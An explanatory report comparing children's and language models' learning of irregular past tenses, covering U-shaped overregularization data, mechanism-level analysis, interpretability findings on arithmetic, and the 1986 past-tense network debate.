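# Learning trajectories as evidence that AI models and humans share internal mechanisms

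## The question and the terms it needs

Children learning English usually start by using the correct past tense of "go", "went". Later, many switch to "goed" before returning to "went". Linguists and psychologists have argued about this pattern since the 1980s because adults do not say "goed", so children must have formed it by adding the "-ed" of "walked" and "played" to a verb that does not take it. Artificial neural networks have been part of that argument from the start, and researchers now extend it to language models. Developers save copies of a model at many points in its training, so a researcher can test the copies in order, much as a psychologist tests children of different ages.

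Suppose a model preferred "went" early in training, "goed" somewhat later, and "went" again at the end, matching the order in which children use these forms. The model and the child might form past tenses in the same way. But the match could also come from similarities between what the child hears and what the model reads, from a pattern that almost any learner shows when faced with a rule and its exceptions, or from the test itself.

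Errors like "goed" are called overregularization, which means applying a regular pattern to an exception. In a U-shaped curve, performance on the same items starts out correct, gets worse, and then recovers. The items must be the same because a child who says "went" correctly, then picks up the verb "catch" and says "catched", has a lower average than before but has not lost any form they knew. In a true U-shaped curve, the learner stops reliably using a form they once had right, which is the feature that interests Sabatelli (2026) in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*.

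Most children learn the past tense less neatly than a U-shaped curve suggests. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, give the example of "come" (first "came", then "comed", then "came" again) and cite earlier observations that many irregular verbs alternate repeatedly between the correct and regularized forms. Children rarely blend the two forms into "camed". Finding how deep the dip is in real children requires counting their errors.

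### How a language model learns, and what developers save

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. These values are random at the start of training. (The random starting point is called the seed, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much of a result is due to chance.) Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step with more text hundreds of thousands of times or more. Nobody tells the program that "went" is the past tense of "go". To test whether a model "says" "goed", researchers usually give it a beginning such as "Yesterday she" and compare the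 probabilities of "goed" and "went".

Learning of this kind from a large corpus is called pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the intermediate stages along with the finished models. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and the second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents.

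Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model's conduct. For the main Olmo 3 models, the developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it to favour the better of two answers, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Childhood has no such boundary between learning language and learning conduct, since children pick up verbs and manners in the same years, often from the same sentences. A model gets most of its grammar from pretraining, so researchers studying errors like "goed" can stop there, while those studying values have to follow the model through post-training as well.

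A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in its training. A researcher who tests many checkpoints, or children of many ages, obtains a learning trajectory, which is the change over time in performance, errors or internal representations. Shah and Varma (2025) point out in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories* that most studies compared finished models with adults. One reason is that for years few developers released any checkpoint except the final one.

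Researchers now have many more saved copies of models to study. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) uses a small model from the older OLMo 2 family with 267 published checkpoints. For post-training, *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three base models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Researchers can also train small models from scratch and save as many copies as they need. *Language acquisition* (2023) did this with 48 seeds of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, and tested each model every 100 training steps to compare them with 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years.

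The spacing of a model's checkpoints limits what its learning curve can show. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed word endings through Pythia, a set of models with 154 checkpoints each, and found that the preference for correct forms begins to climb before the model has read about 100 million tokens. The Olmo 3 release has no checkpoints from near that point, so its curve misses the beginning of the climb. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on no more words than a child might hear, ask for a checkpoint every million words up to ten million, then every ten million up to a hundred million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives comparison with children's trajectories as a reason for the rule.

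### What two learners can share

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out a minimal definition used by philosophers of science, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and organisation produce it. When a speaker or a model forms a past tense, the phenomenon is the word produced, and the mechanism is whatever happens inside the speaker or model to produce it.

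Two learners can have the same behaviour, the same method of computing that behaviour, or the same physical parts. This distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The top level is the problem a system solves, the middle level is the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the bottom level is the physical system that carries out those steps. The same method can run on very different physical systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a sorting procedure that can run as code on two kinds of computer or be carried out by a person with index cards.

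In this report, two systems share a mechanism if they perform corresponding operations on corresponding information, whatever they are made of. A child's brain and a computer chip have different physical parts, and anyone can check whether their outputs agree. The open question is whether they produce those outputs by the same method.

The scheme fits neural networks a little awkwardly, because nobody wrote down a method and then built it. Ku and colleagues concede that networks blur the line between the method and its physical realisation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that a network has no single correct division into parts. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as an organ contains cells, and the useful level depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

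### Two ways of adding

Two pupils can give the same answers to addition problems while using different methods. Suppose Anna and Ben each add 36 and 59. Anna works from the right, as schools teach, and carries the 1. Ben works from the left. Before writing each digit, he checks the next column to the right and adds one if the digits in that column alone total ten or more. Both write 95, and they will always agree when adding two-digit numbers whose total is below 100.

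Anna and Ben are next given 147 + 255. Anna writes 402. Ben starts with 1 + 2 = 3, looks at 4 + 5 = 9, sees no ten, and leaves the 3. In the middle column, he looks at 7 + 5 and does find a ten, so the 9 becomes 10 and he writes 0. The last digit is 2, so his answer is 302. Unlike the correct answers, this mistake helps identify Ben's method, because it is off by exactly one missed carry and few other methods would produce it.

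Ben's method is a simplified version of one that Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) attribute to language models in *The Lookahead Limitation*. They found that a one-digit lookahead works fairly well for adding two numbers but breaks down when adding more than two, because the carries become more complicated. Ordinary tests can miss such a flaw. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes an earlier small network that added five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where the 1 carries through four columns.

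Networks can end up with different methods even when they learn from the same sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add as one does on a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1, except that their clock had 59 hours. The networks placed each number at a point on a circle. Some then added the two angles, a method with the name Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two points and worked out which slice of the circle it lay in, which the researchers named Pizza. Each method gives every candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score:

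- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the extra factor in Pizza shrinks towards zero when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Pizza networks compensate for this by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues restricted such a network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular distances between the two numbers. A Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

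Whether Clock and Pizza are two methods or one depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out a more abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets overlap at the right one. (For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.) Both teams can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. Anyone who claims that a child and a model share a mechanism therefore has to state the level at which they share it.

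Asking a learner how it reached an answer reveals little about its internal mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one internal path that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. But when asked for its method, the model described carrying the 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of three other language models and propose that they use a form of Clock.

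Like a correct total below 100, "went" at the end of learning is compatible with more than one mechanism. A learner with a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for exceptions will produce it, and so will a learner with a single web of associations and no rule. Any visible difference between the two is likely to appear during learning, in which verbs they get wrong, when they do so, and what wrong forms they produce. Williams and colleagues argue more generally for examining edge cases and patterns of breakdown as signatures of a particular algorithm.

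*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a simple formula for how accuracy in arithmetic falls as numbers get longer. The formula fits two of three language models. The third, Gemini Pro, made errors in an erratic pattern until the researchers' prompt imposed one fixed procedure, and then the formula fitted it too. Without examining the model's internals, the researchers inferred that it had been using different methods for different lengths, which seems reasonable. But errors can only narrow the list of candidate methods, and a U-shaped curve is consistent with many of them.

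### Four explanations of a match

A model that goes from "went" to "goed" and back to "went" may do so because it shares a mechanism with children, because its input resembles theirs, because learning in general tends to follow this pattern, or because of how the researcher measured it. More than one of these explanations can be true.

If both learners share a mechanism, they should match in more than their learning curves. They should make errors on the same verbs and produce the same wrong forms, and interfering with the responsible parts of the model should change its errors in a predictable way.

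Similar input could produce similar learning trajectories without shared internal mechanisms. "Go" and "come" are very common verbs both in speech to children and in print, while regular verbs are far more numerous but mostly rarer individually. This imbalance could lead two quite different learners to make similar errors. Shah and Varma warn that an apparent developmental sequence in a model might also be an artifact of the order of its training data. In other respects, a model's input is very different from a child's. Models are trained on orders of magnitude more words than children hear, and children also see and touch what people are talking about. BabyLM partly closes this gap with a standard collection of 100 million words, about 28 million of which are speech to children.

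The explanation from learning in general has some direct support. Sabatelli trained a small network to reproduce a wavy line with one stretch moved out of place, a task with no words. The network's error on the displaced stretch fell, rose sharply, and fell again, although the mix of examples never changed. The rise almost disappeared with one of the four line shapes, so learning does not always produce this pattern. Still, if a curve-fitting network with 256 hidden units can produce a U-shaped curve, then a U-shaped curve in a language model is weak evidence of anything specifically human. Agreement among language models is weak evidence too. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models with different starting points, and even different training texts, learn grammar along similar paths, but this could be true whether or not children follow the same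 path.

The way a test measures accuracy can create a dip in the learning curve or hide one. Many tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and count how often the model gives the better sentence the higher probability. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) ran such tests on 705 checkpoints and found U-shaped curves for many grammatical phenomena. For one test, it also split the sentence scores into the parts from the noun phrase and the verb phrase, and traced a bias in them that changed during training. Such a shift can lower accuracy without any change in the model's grasp of the grammar.

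Smaller choices also matter. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues added a full stop to "I love books" and "I love book" before comparing them, because "I love book" could otherwise be the start of "I love book clubs". Interpreting a mismatch between model and child requires the same care, because differences in their input or a coarse test can hide a method they share.

### Why the mechanism matters beyond grammar

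People hope that AI models will extend concepts such as harm and honesty to new cases as humans would. Developers can check a model's judgments only on the cases they think of, and any finite list of cases fits more than one way of extending a concept. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both "plus" and "quus". Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. They report that models scored near ceiling on additions of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

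Anna and Ben were both trying to compute the same thing, but Ben's shortcut sometimes failed. Someone who computes "quus" has a different target. A model's concept of harm could differ from the human one in either way, and knowing the mechanism would help predict where. Anthropic gives a similar reason for studying the inside of its models, which is that it would let people check whether a model is aligned with human values. A learning trajectory is at best indirect evidence about that mechanism, and even weaker evidence that a model's values can be trusted. Barman and colleagues add that, even if the learning curves match, other speakers keep correcting a person who misuses a word, while a model under test is compared with a fixed set of past judgments.

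## What children do with irregular verbs

A child who says "walked" may only be repeating a word they have heard. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko (1958) tested whether children can form such words themselves by using words she had made up. She showed a child a drawing of a bird-like animal, called it a wug, then showed two of them and waited for the child to finish the sentence "There are two". For verbs, she described someone who knew how to do an action with an invented name, then asked what that person did yesterday. No child could have memorised the answers, so a correct answer had to come from applying a pattern to a new word.

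*Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) reviews the wug test and later experiments. Children readily turn an invented verb like "rick" into "ricked", and they often add "-ed" to a real irregular verb when an experimenter supplies it. (Anyone who repeats the test on a language model needs new words, because textbooks have printed "wug" for decades.) The test doesn't show how often children add "-ed" to the wrong verbs in ordinary talk, which has to be measured from recordings.

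### How often children make the error

Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5 per cent. The 1990 report is an earlier version of the same study, with 69 children, and gives the figures child by child. It measures the error rate as:

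overregularized forms ÷ (overregularized forms + correct irregular past forms)

An utterance like "yesterday I go" counts neither as a correct past tense nor as an error like "goed", because the child has left the past tense unmarked rather than marked it wrongly.

Of the 25 children with transcripts of their own, only three had rates above 8 per cent. Abe's rate, 23 per cent, was far above the rest. His father recorded him at home for more than two years, and *The Acquisition of Regular and Irregular Past Tense Forms* (Kuczaj, 1977) describes his speech alongside that of 14 other children.

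An average over several years could hide a few months of constant errors, so Marcus and colleagues also looked at each month separately. In their worst months, Adam's error rate was 6 per cent, Sarah's 12, Eve's 21 and Abe's about 50. All four children kept using the correct forms alongside the wrong ones, so none went through the stage, often described in textbooks, at which "goed" replaces "went".

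Accuracy still dips, though only slightly. Adam produced 424 correct irregular past forms before his first recorded error. If his error rate *p* had been constant, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)⁴²⁴, or about 6 in 10,000. Sarah's run of 253 was about as unlikely. Eve made her first error after only eight correct forms, which could easily be chance. The children also made errors on verbs they had already used correctly. Adam had earlier used the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularized, so his speech meets the requirement that a U-shaped curve involve the same items.

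Children take years to stop overregularizing. Adam overregularized "feel" shortly before his third birthday and again in his last recording, at age five. In other researchers' samples, the rate was 2.8 per cent among first-graders and roughly 0.8 per cent among fourth-graders. A model that moved from "went" to almost always using "goed" and back would have a U-shaped curve, but its curve would differ from these children's.

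### What an average can hide

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argues that the overall error rate would be low even if children went through a period of frequent errors with each verb. The recordings contain only 1 or 2 per cent of what the children said, and common verbs dominate the total.

Suppose that a child who has just learned "saw" finds "saw" and "seed" equally good, and shifts steadily towards "saw" over the next 50 uses. About a quarter of those uses will be errors. If the child uses the verb 50 times a week, this period lasts one week, and a recording of 2 per cent of the child's speech will include one use from it, out of some 150 recorded over three years. If the child uses the verb once a week, the period lasts about a year, and the recording will include one use from it out of only three. Errors should therefore be easiest to see in the rarer verbs.

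Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, cite Maratsos's figures for a child called Adam, whose overregularization rate was 3.6 per cent overall but 54 per cent for the 22 verbs recorded fewer than ten times each. Marcus and colleagues left such verbs out of several analyses because one error changes a verb's rate so much. The rate for any one of these verbs is therefore unreliable, but the average over all 22 is more reliable.

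Their own table for Abe also supports this. For 35 of his 66 verbs, at least half of the recorded past forms were errors, although his overall error rate was 23 per cent. Many of those verbs appear only a few times, but "come" was wrong in 54 of 73 uses and "hear" in 27 of 38. By contrast, "say" was wrong in 3 of 280 uses.

Maslen and colleagues had much denser recordings of a boy they call Brian, covering 8 to 10 per cent of his speech for much of the study. His overall error rate was 7.81 per cent, but it reached 43.5 per cent in one sample shortly before his third birthday. Before his first recorded "goed", the recordings contained 21 correct uses of "went" by Brian and 1,040 by his mother. He then said "goed" 11 times in about two months.

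Kuczaj's 14 other children also had higher rates, and eight were above 25 per cent. Marcus and colleagues attribute this to small samples, which averaged 79 irregular past forms per child. Chance alone seems an unlikely explanation, because a child with a true rate of 2.5 per cent would make about two errors in 79 forms, compared with about 20 at a rate of 25 per cent.

The two sides' numbers are compatible. Marcus and colleagues show that most children use the correct form most of the time throughout the period. Maratsos shows that children can still make frequent and lasting errors on particular verbs, though his evidence is detailed records of only three children. If a researcher tests a model on a list of verbs and weights them equally, the result will be closer to Maratsos's figure. To compare the model with the 2.5 per cent, the researcher has to weight each verb by how often children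 use it.

The error rate also depends on how children are prompted. In one sentence-completion experiment that Marcus and colleagues review, five- and six-year-olds made the error 49 per cent of the time. In such tasks, the experimenter says the plain verb ("This is a girl who knows how to swing") just before the child must produce the past tense, which may make "swinged" more likely. Abe's conversations support this explanation. An adult had just used the plain verb before 10.4 per cent of his errors, but before only 4.4 per cent of his correct forms of the same verbs. A prompt that gives a model the plain verb is closer to the experiment than to conversation.

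If each verb has its own period of errors, there should be many small dips in accuracy at different times. The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman reported such dips in networks they trained around 1990. Marcus and colleagues object that the networks' accuracy started low and rose overall, with only small downward wiggles. They add that a single correct use followed by an error doesn't prove there was a dip, since a series of coin flips would contain the same pattern. A fall in accuracy on a verb counts as a dip only if it is larger than chance would produce.

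### Which verbs go wrong

The more often parents use an irregular past form, the less often their child gets it wrong. Marcus and colleagues found this tendency in all 19 children they tested. The correlation was −0.45 for Abe and averaged −0.33 for the other 18. Brian's errors fit the same pattern, as he overregularized 23.1 per cent of the time on verbs recorded fewer than ten times and 1.85 per cent of the time on those recorded at least a hundred times.

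Similar-sounding verbs matter less. For each irregular verb, Marcus and colleagues added up how often adults used other irregular verbs that rhyme with it in both present and past, as "cling" and "clung" do with "sting" and "stung". Verbs with higher totals tended to have fewer errors in nine of ten children, but the average correlation was only −0.08. They did the same with rhyming regular verbs, which might be expected to lead children to add "-ed" to the irregular verb, and found no reliable effect.

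In 1982, Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin sorted irregular verbs into classes and found that preschool children's error rates ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, depending on the class. Verbs that end in a changing vowel, such as "know" ("knew") and "fly" ("flew"), were especially prone to errors. Verbs ending in "t" or "d" were less prone to them, perhaps because they already sound like past tenses, and children often left them unchanged.

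Bybee and Slobin suggested that a child has trouble linking "see" with "saw" because the two share so little sound. Marcus and colleagues counted the sounds each pair shares and found no clear effect, but they concede that the count is a crude measure of similarity. According to Maratsos, the linguist Joseph Stemberger found another influence in Abe's speech. Abe tended to choose whichever form had the vowel he used more often overall, favouring "comed" over "came" but "found" over "finded".

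Children seem not to overregularize "forget". Maratsos could find no recorded case, and he guesses that the three-syllable "forgetted" is too clumsy to say. Patterns specific to one verb make a good test of a model, because a general tendency to prefer "-ed" would not produce them.

### Which wrong forms children produce

Children can add "-ed" to the plain verb ("goed", "eated") or to the irregular past form ("wented", "ated"). In the 1990 tally, about one error in seven used the past form. Abe made most of these errors, and without his data the figure is about one in 13.

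Which kind of error is more common may change with age. Of the 14 children Kuczaj studied, the nine youngest made more errors like "eated", while four of the five oldest made more like "ated". Kuczaj calls the shift in older children only a tendency, and Abe's more common error switched back and forth during his fifth year. Individual verbs can also differ from the overall pattern, as with "drive", where ten of Brian's 11 errors were "droved".

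Before these errors become common, children often use a bare form, as in "I drop the ball" for something that happened yesterday. Kuczaj found that bare forms largely disappear once a child reliably adds "-ed" to regular verbs, and that overregularization takes their place. At two and a half, Abe marked the past tense on 64.3 per cent of the regular verbs that needed it and overregularized 2.4 per cent of his irregular verbs. At three, the figures were 100 and 45.5 per cent. The 1992 monograph reports the same link between the first errors and reliable marking of regular verbs.

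A child who uses bare forms does not necessarily have the wrong grammar. In *When Children's Production Deviates From Observed Input*, Barak, Harmon and colleagues (2023) built a statistical model that learned which endings go with which meanings. It went through a stage of using bare forms for past events, even though it had already acquired "-ed". The bare form is so frequent in speech to children that it is easy to produce, while the link between "-ed" and the past takes longer to learn. Two versions of the model with part of that link built in did not go through this stage.

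Children can also make the opposite mistake and extend an irregular pattern, saying "brang" for "brought" by analogy with "sang". Bybee and Slobin found such errors extremely rare in preschool children, and Marcus and colleagues found very few in their transcripts.

### One system or two

In the dual-route account, a child forming the past tense of "go" searches memory for the past form. If the child finds "went", that form blocks the regular rule and the child says "went". If the search fails, the rule adds "-ed" and the child says "goed". The search fails more often in children than in adults because children have heard each form fewer times. Adults make the same kind of error with rare verbs, such as "strived" for "strove" (Marcus, 1996, *Why do children say "breaked"?*).

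The account also explains why errors come late. A two-year-old who fails to recall "went" can say "go" instead. Once the child treats past-tense marking as compulsory, "go" is no longer an option, so the same lapse of memory produces "goed", even though the child's memory has not become worse.

In single-route accounts, one system of associations links the sound of a verb to the sound of its past tense, without a separate rule for regular verbs. Every verb the child learns adjusts the same links. Regular verbs strengthen the link to "-ed", and hearing "went" strengthens the exception. The child says "goed" when the regular pattern temporarily outweighs the exception. The best-known single-route account is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland published in 1986.

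| | Dual-route account | Single-route account |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the errors | Compulsory tense marking, combined with imperfect memory | More regular verbs, or a larger share of them |
| Similar regular verbs | No effect | More errors |
| Similar irregular verbs | Fewer errors, if memory works by association | Fewer errors |
| Once the child knows the correct form | Errors are rare | Errors can continue for a long time |

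Some of the evidence favours two routes. Rhyming regular verbs had no detectable effect, and the share of regular verbs in what adults said to Adam, Eve and Sarah was about a quarter both before and after the first errors. The children learned more regular verbs over time, but Marcus and colleagues found no consistent link between spurts in that growth and the error rate. They also cite an experiment by the psychologist Peter Gordon, in which children called a monster that eats mice a "mice-eater" but never called one that eats rats a "rats-eater". Even children who said "mouses" avoided "mouses-eater", as if they had built that plural by rule rather than stored it as a word.

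Other evidence fits a single route better. Brian's errors with plural nouns, such as "mans", began about three months before his errors with verbs. Maslen and colleagues link this to regular forms being a much larger majority among nouns than among verbs. The recordings of Brian contain 899 regular and 19 irregular plurals, compared with 171 regular and 52 irregular past tenses. "Droved" is also hard for the dual-route account to explain, because finding "drove" should have blocked the rule. Marcus and colleagues reply that a child may retrieve "drove" without the information that it is a past tense, and so treat it as a plain verb. That could explain an occasional slip, but Brian said "droved" repeatedly and already knew "drive".

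The duration of the errors is harder to reconcile with the dual-route account. Maratsos traced the 15 verbs for which Abe's records are richest. Only for "fall" did errors drop away quickly after the correct form appeared. Errors lasted much longer for eight verbs, including "eat" and "go", and showed no clear decline for three others. Abe hardly ever made errors on the remaining three, "say", "find" and "forget". He was a fluent child with a large vocabulary, so poor memory for words is an unlikely explanation. But he began using regular past tenses unusually early relative to irregular ones, which may have given "-ed" a stronger start.

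Neither side claims that children's errors settle whether they use rules. Maratsos points out that a slow competition between "went" and "goed" could occur in a system with rules as well as in a network. Marcus and colleagues accept that someone might design a single network that behaves as children do.

### What a model has to reproduce

The features below are ordered from the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism to the most distinctive. Many learners could produce the first, while the last few depend on details of English and of how children learn it.

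1. Accuracy falls on verbs that the model previously got right, by more than chance would explain, and later recovers.
2. A long period of correct forms comes before the first errors. The errors begin at about the time the model reliably marks the past tense of regular verbs, as bare forms fade.
3. With verbs weighted by how often children use them, the error rate is a few per cent for most training runs, though an occasional run may exceed 20 per cent. Correct forms remain in the majority overall, and recovery is slow.
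4. Rare irregular verbs have many more errors than common ones. Some go wrong more often than not, even after the model has produced their correct forms.
5. Similar irregular verbs protect each other slightly, while similar regular verbs have little or no effect.
6. The errors fall on the same verbs as children's. Verbs like "know" and "fly" are vulnerable, those ending in "t" or "d" resist "-ed", and "forget" stays correct.
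7. The wrong forms occur in the same proportions. "Goed" is the usual type, "wented" is a minority that may grow later in learning, and "brang" is extremely rare.

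## Checking the training schedule: past-tense networks

Researchers can make a network's accuracy fall and recover, as a child's does, just by choosing the order in which it receives verbs. The best-known case comes from *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), which started the past-tense debate. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn the sound of a verb's plain form into the sound of its past tense. The network had no rules or list of words, only connections of different strengths, yet for a while it favoured forms like "gived" for verbs it had earlier got right. Critics soon pointed out that these errors began exactly when the training data changed, an objection that applies to any comparison of a model's learning curve with a child's.

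### How the 1986 network worked

The network has 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. Every input unit connects to every output unit, with no units in between, for a total of 211,600 connections.

Words vary in length, but the number of units is fixed, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came" has the sounds "k", long "a" and "m", which give three groups: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible groups, too many for the computers of the time, so each unit stands for a combination of types of sound instead. One unit turns on for any stop or nasal consonant followed by a vowel and another such consonant, as in "came", "dip" and "map". Each group of three sounds turns on 16 units, plus some extra ones for similar groups. Verbs that sound alike therefore share many units, and a change made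 for one verb affects the others.

Training on a single verb has four steps:

1. The program turns on the input units for the plain form, such as "come".
2. For each output unit *i*, it adds up the strengths *w* of the connections from all the input units that are on. In symbols, netᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off.
3. The output unit turns on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(netᵢ − *θ*ᵢ)/*T*)). Here *θ*ᵢ is the unit's threshold, and *T* sets how random the output is.
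4. The program compares each output unit with the correct past tense, "came". If a unit is off but should be on, the program adds 1 to its connections from the active input units and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit is on but should be off, the program does the opposite. Units that are already right stay as they are.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten very common verbs. Eight were irregular, including "come", "go" and "give", and two were regular, "look" and "live". After ten passes through these verbs, they added 410 less common ones, of which 334 were regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. They reasoned that children hear all kinds of verbs from the start but can learn a verb's past tense only once they know its present tense well. Children would therefore learn the past tenses of common verbs first, then those of many more verbs,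 most of them regular. They conceded that their schedule exaggerated how sudden this change is.

For the first ten passes, the regular and irregular verbs improved together. Accuracy on the eight irregular verbs dropped on pass 11, when the new verbs were added. Until about pass 30, their "-ed" forms had greater combined strength than their correct forms. The correct forms then slowly became stronger again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

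Some finer details also resembled children's speech. The network was most prone to add "-ed" to verbs like "blow" and least prone to add it to verbs like "feel", roughly as in Bybee and Slobin's preschoolers. Errors like "wented" grew relative to errors like "goed", and the two were about equally strong by pass 100. The researchers then tested 86 verbs that were new to the network. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was among its strong answers, and it also produced "clung" for "cling". But it gave "squawked" as a past tense of "squat" and "membled" for "mail".

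Strange answers like these could not have appeared in the learning curve, because during training the researchers compared the strength of only four likely forms of each irregular verb: the correct form, the unchanged verb, and the two types of overregularization. Letting the network build its own answers throughout would have taken more than three years of computer time. The whole curve also comes from a single run.

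### Why the exceptions got worse

Rumelhart and McClelland explain the dip with a much smaller network with eight input and eight output units. Every input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 possible patterns, 17 follow the rule. The exception is 1-4-7, which stays 1-4-7 and represents an irregular past tense such as "went".

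At first, the network received only this exception and one regular pattern, 2-5-8. After 20 presentations of each, it got each output unit right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training so far required it to swap 7 for 8, because the only input containing 7 was the exception. The researchers then trained it on all 18 patterns. Nine of these contain 7 and so use the connection from input 7 to output 8. Eight of the nine require an 8 in the output. Each time the network failed to turn on 8 for one of those eight, that connection grew stronger, and only mistakes on the exception could weaken it.

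After ten passes, the network swapped 7 and 8 in the exception too, and after 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, the exception became the main source of corrections. The connections from 1 and 4 then grew strong enough to override the rule when both units were active. After 500 passes, the network was nearly always right.

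This explains how a single set of connections can lose an exception and then recover it. It also predicts that the early success depends on the exception having little competition. A network trained on all 18 patterns from the start would probably learn the exception late, with no early period of getting it right.

### The objection about timing

Two years later, Pinker and Prince published the longest critique of the network, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They observed that the dip starts exactly when training switches from the first set of verbs to the second, which raises the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. The training schedule causes this change, not anything inside the network. With a different schedule, they argued, the network could just as easily overregularize first and then become accurate, and almost any curve would be possible.

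Pinker and Prince then checked whether children's vocabularies go through such a jump. The psychologist Roger Brown had recorded three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, and his unpublished notes listed the verbs each child used at five stages. About half of each child's different verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise before the errors began. The difference between the children and the network is larger when every use of a verb is counted. Regular verbs made up about a quarter of the verbs that adults said to these children, but four in five of the network's examples after pass 10. The network had received "go" and "went" only ten times in the first phase, and Pinker and Prince wondered whether 190 early presentations would have fixed the irregular forms so firmly that later training never displaced them.

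Their second argument uses plural nouns. Only four of the 25 most common countable nouns in English are irregular, so a child never has a vocabulary in which irregular plurals dominate. Even so, Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before his first "foots", and Sarah said it 18 times before hers. If errors are rare, chance could produce runs this short, so this argument is weaker than the one from verbs.

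Pinker and Prince also concede that a learner that forms explicit rules could go through the same dip, for much the same reason. In their example, "spoke" has a strength of 0.75. The regular rule matches "speak" less closely, so its strength is 0.2 times the number of verbs that have supported it. After two such verbs the rule scores 0.4 and the learner still says "spoke", but after four it scores 0.8 and the learner says "speaked". The numbers are only illustrative, but they demonstrate how two very different mechanisms can produce the same curve when the supply of regular verbs grows. Even with a realistic schedule, then, a match between the 1986 network and children couldn't have settled the argument between single-route and dual-route accounts.

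Their own explanation of the timing is that young children memorise "go" and "went" as separate words, and start making errors when they work out that one is the past tense of the other. The 1986 network could not go through this step because its training data always paired the two forms.

### Gradual vocabularies

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman replied with networks that had an extra layer of units between input and output. In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (1991), they trained a network on artificial words of a fixed length, using four kinds of change modelled on English: arbitrary ("go", "went"), none ("hit", "hit"), a change of vowel ("ring", "rang") and an added ending. The network showed U-shaped effects, but according to Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell it did not completely master the task, so the recovery that ends the child's curve was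 incomplete.

Plunkett and Marchman (1993) examine the training schedule in *From rote learning to system building*. They argue that gradual growth in the set of verbs a network learns from causes the shift from correct memorised forms to overregularization, and that a single network can make this shift without a separate mechanism for rules.

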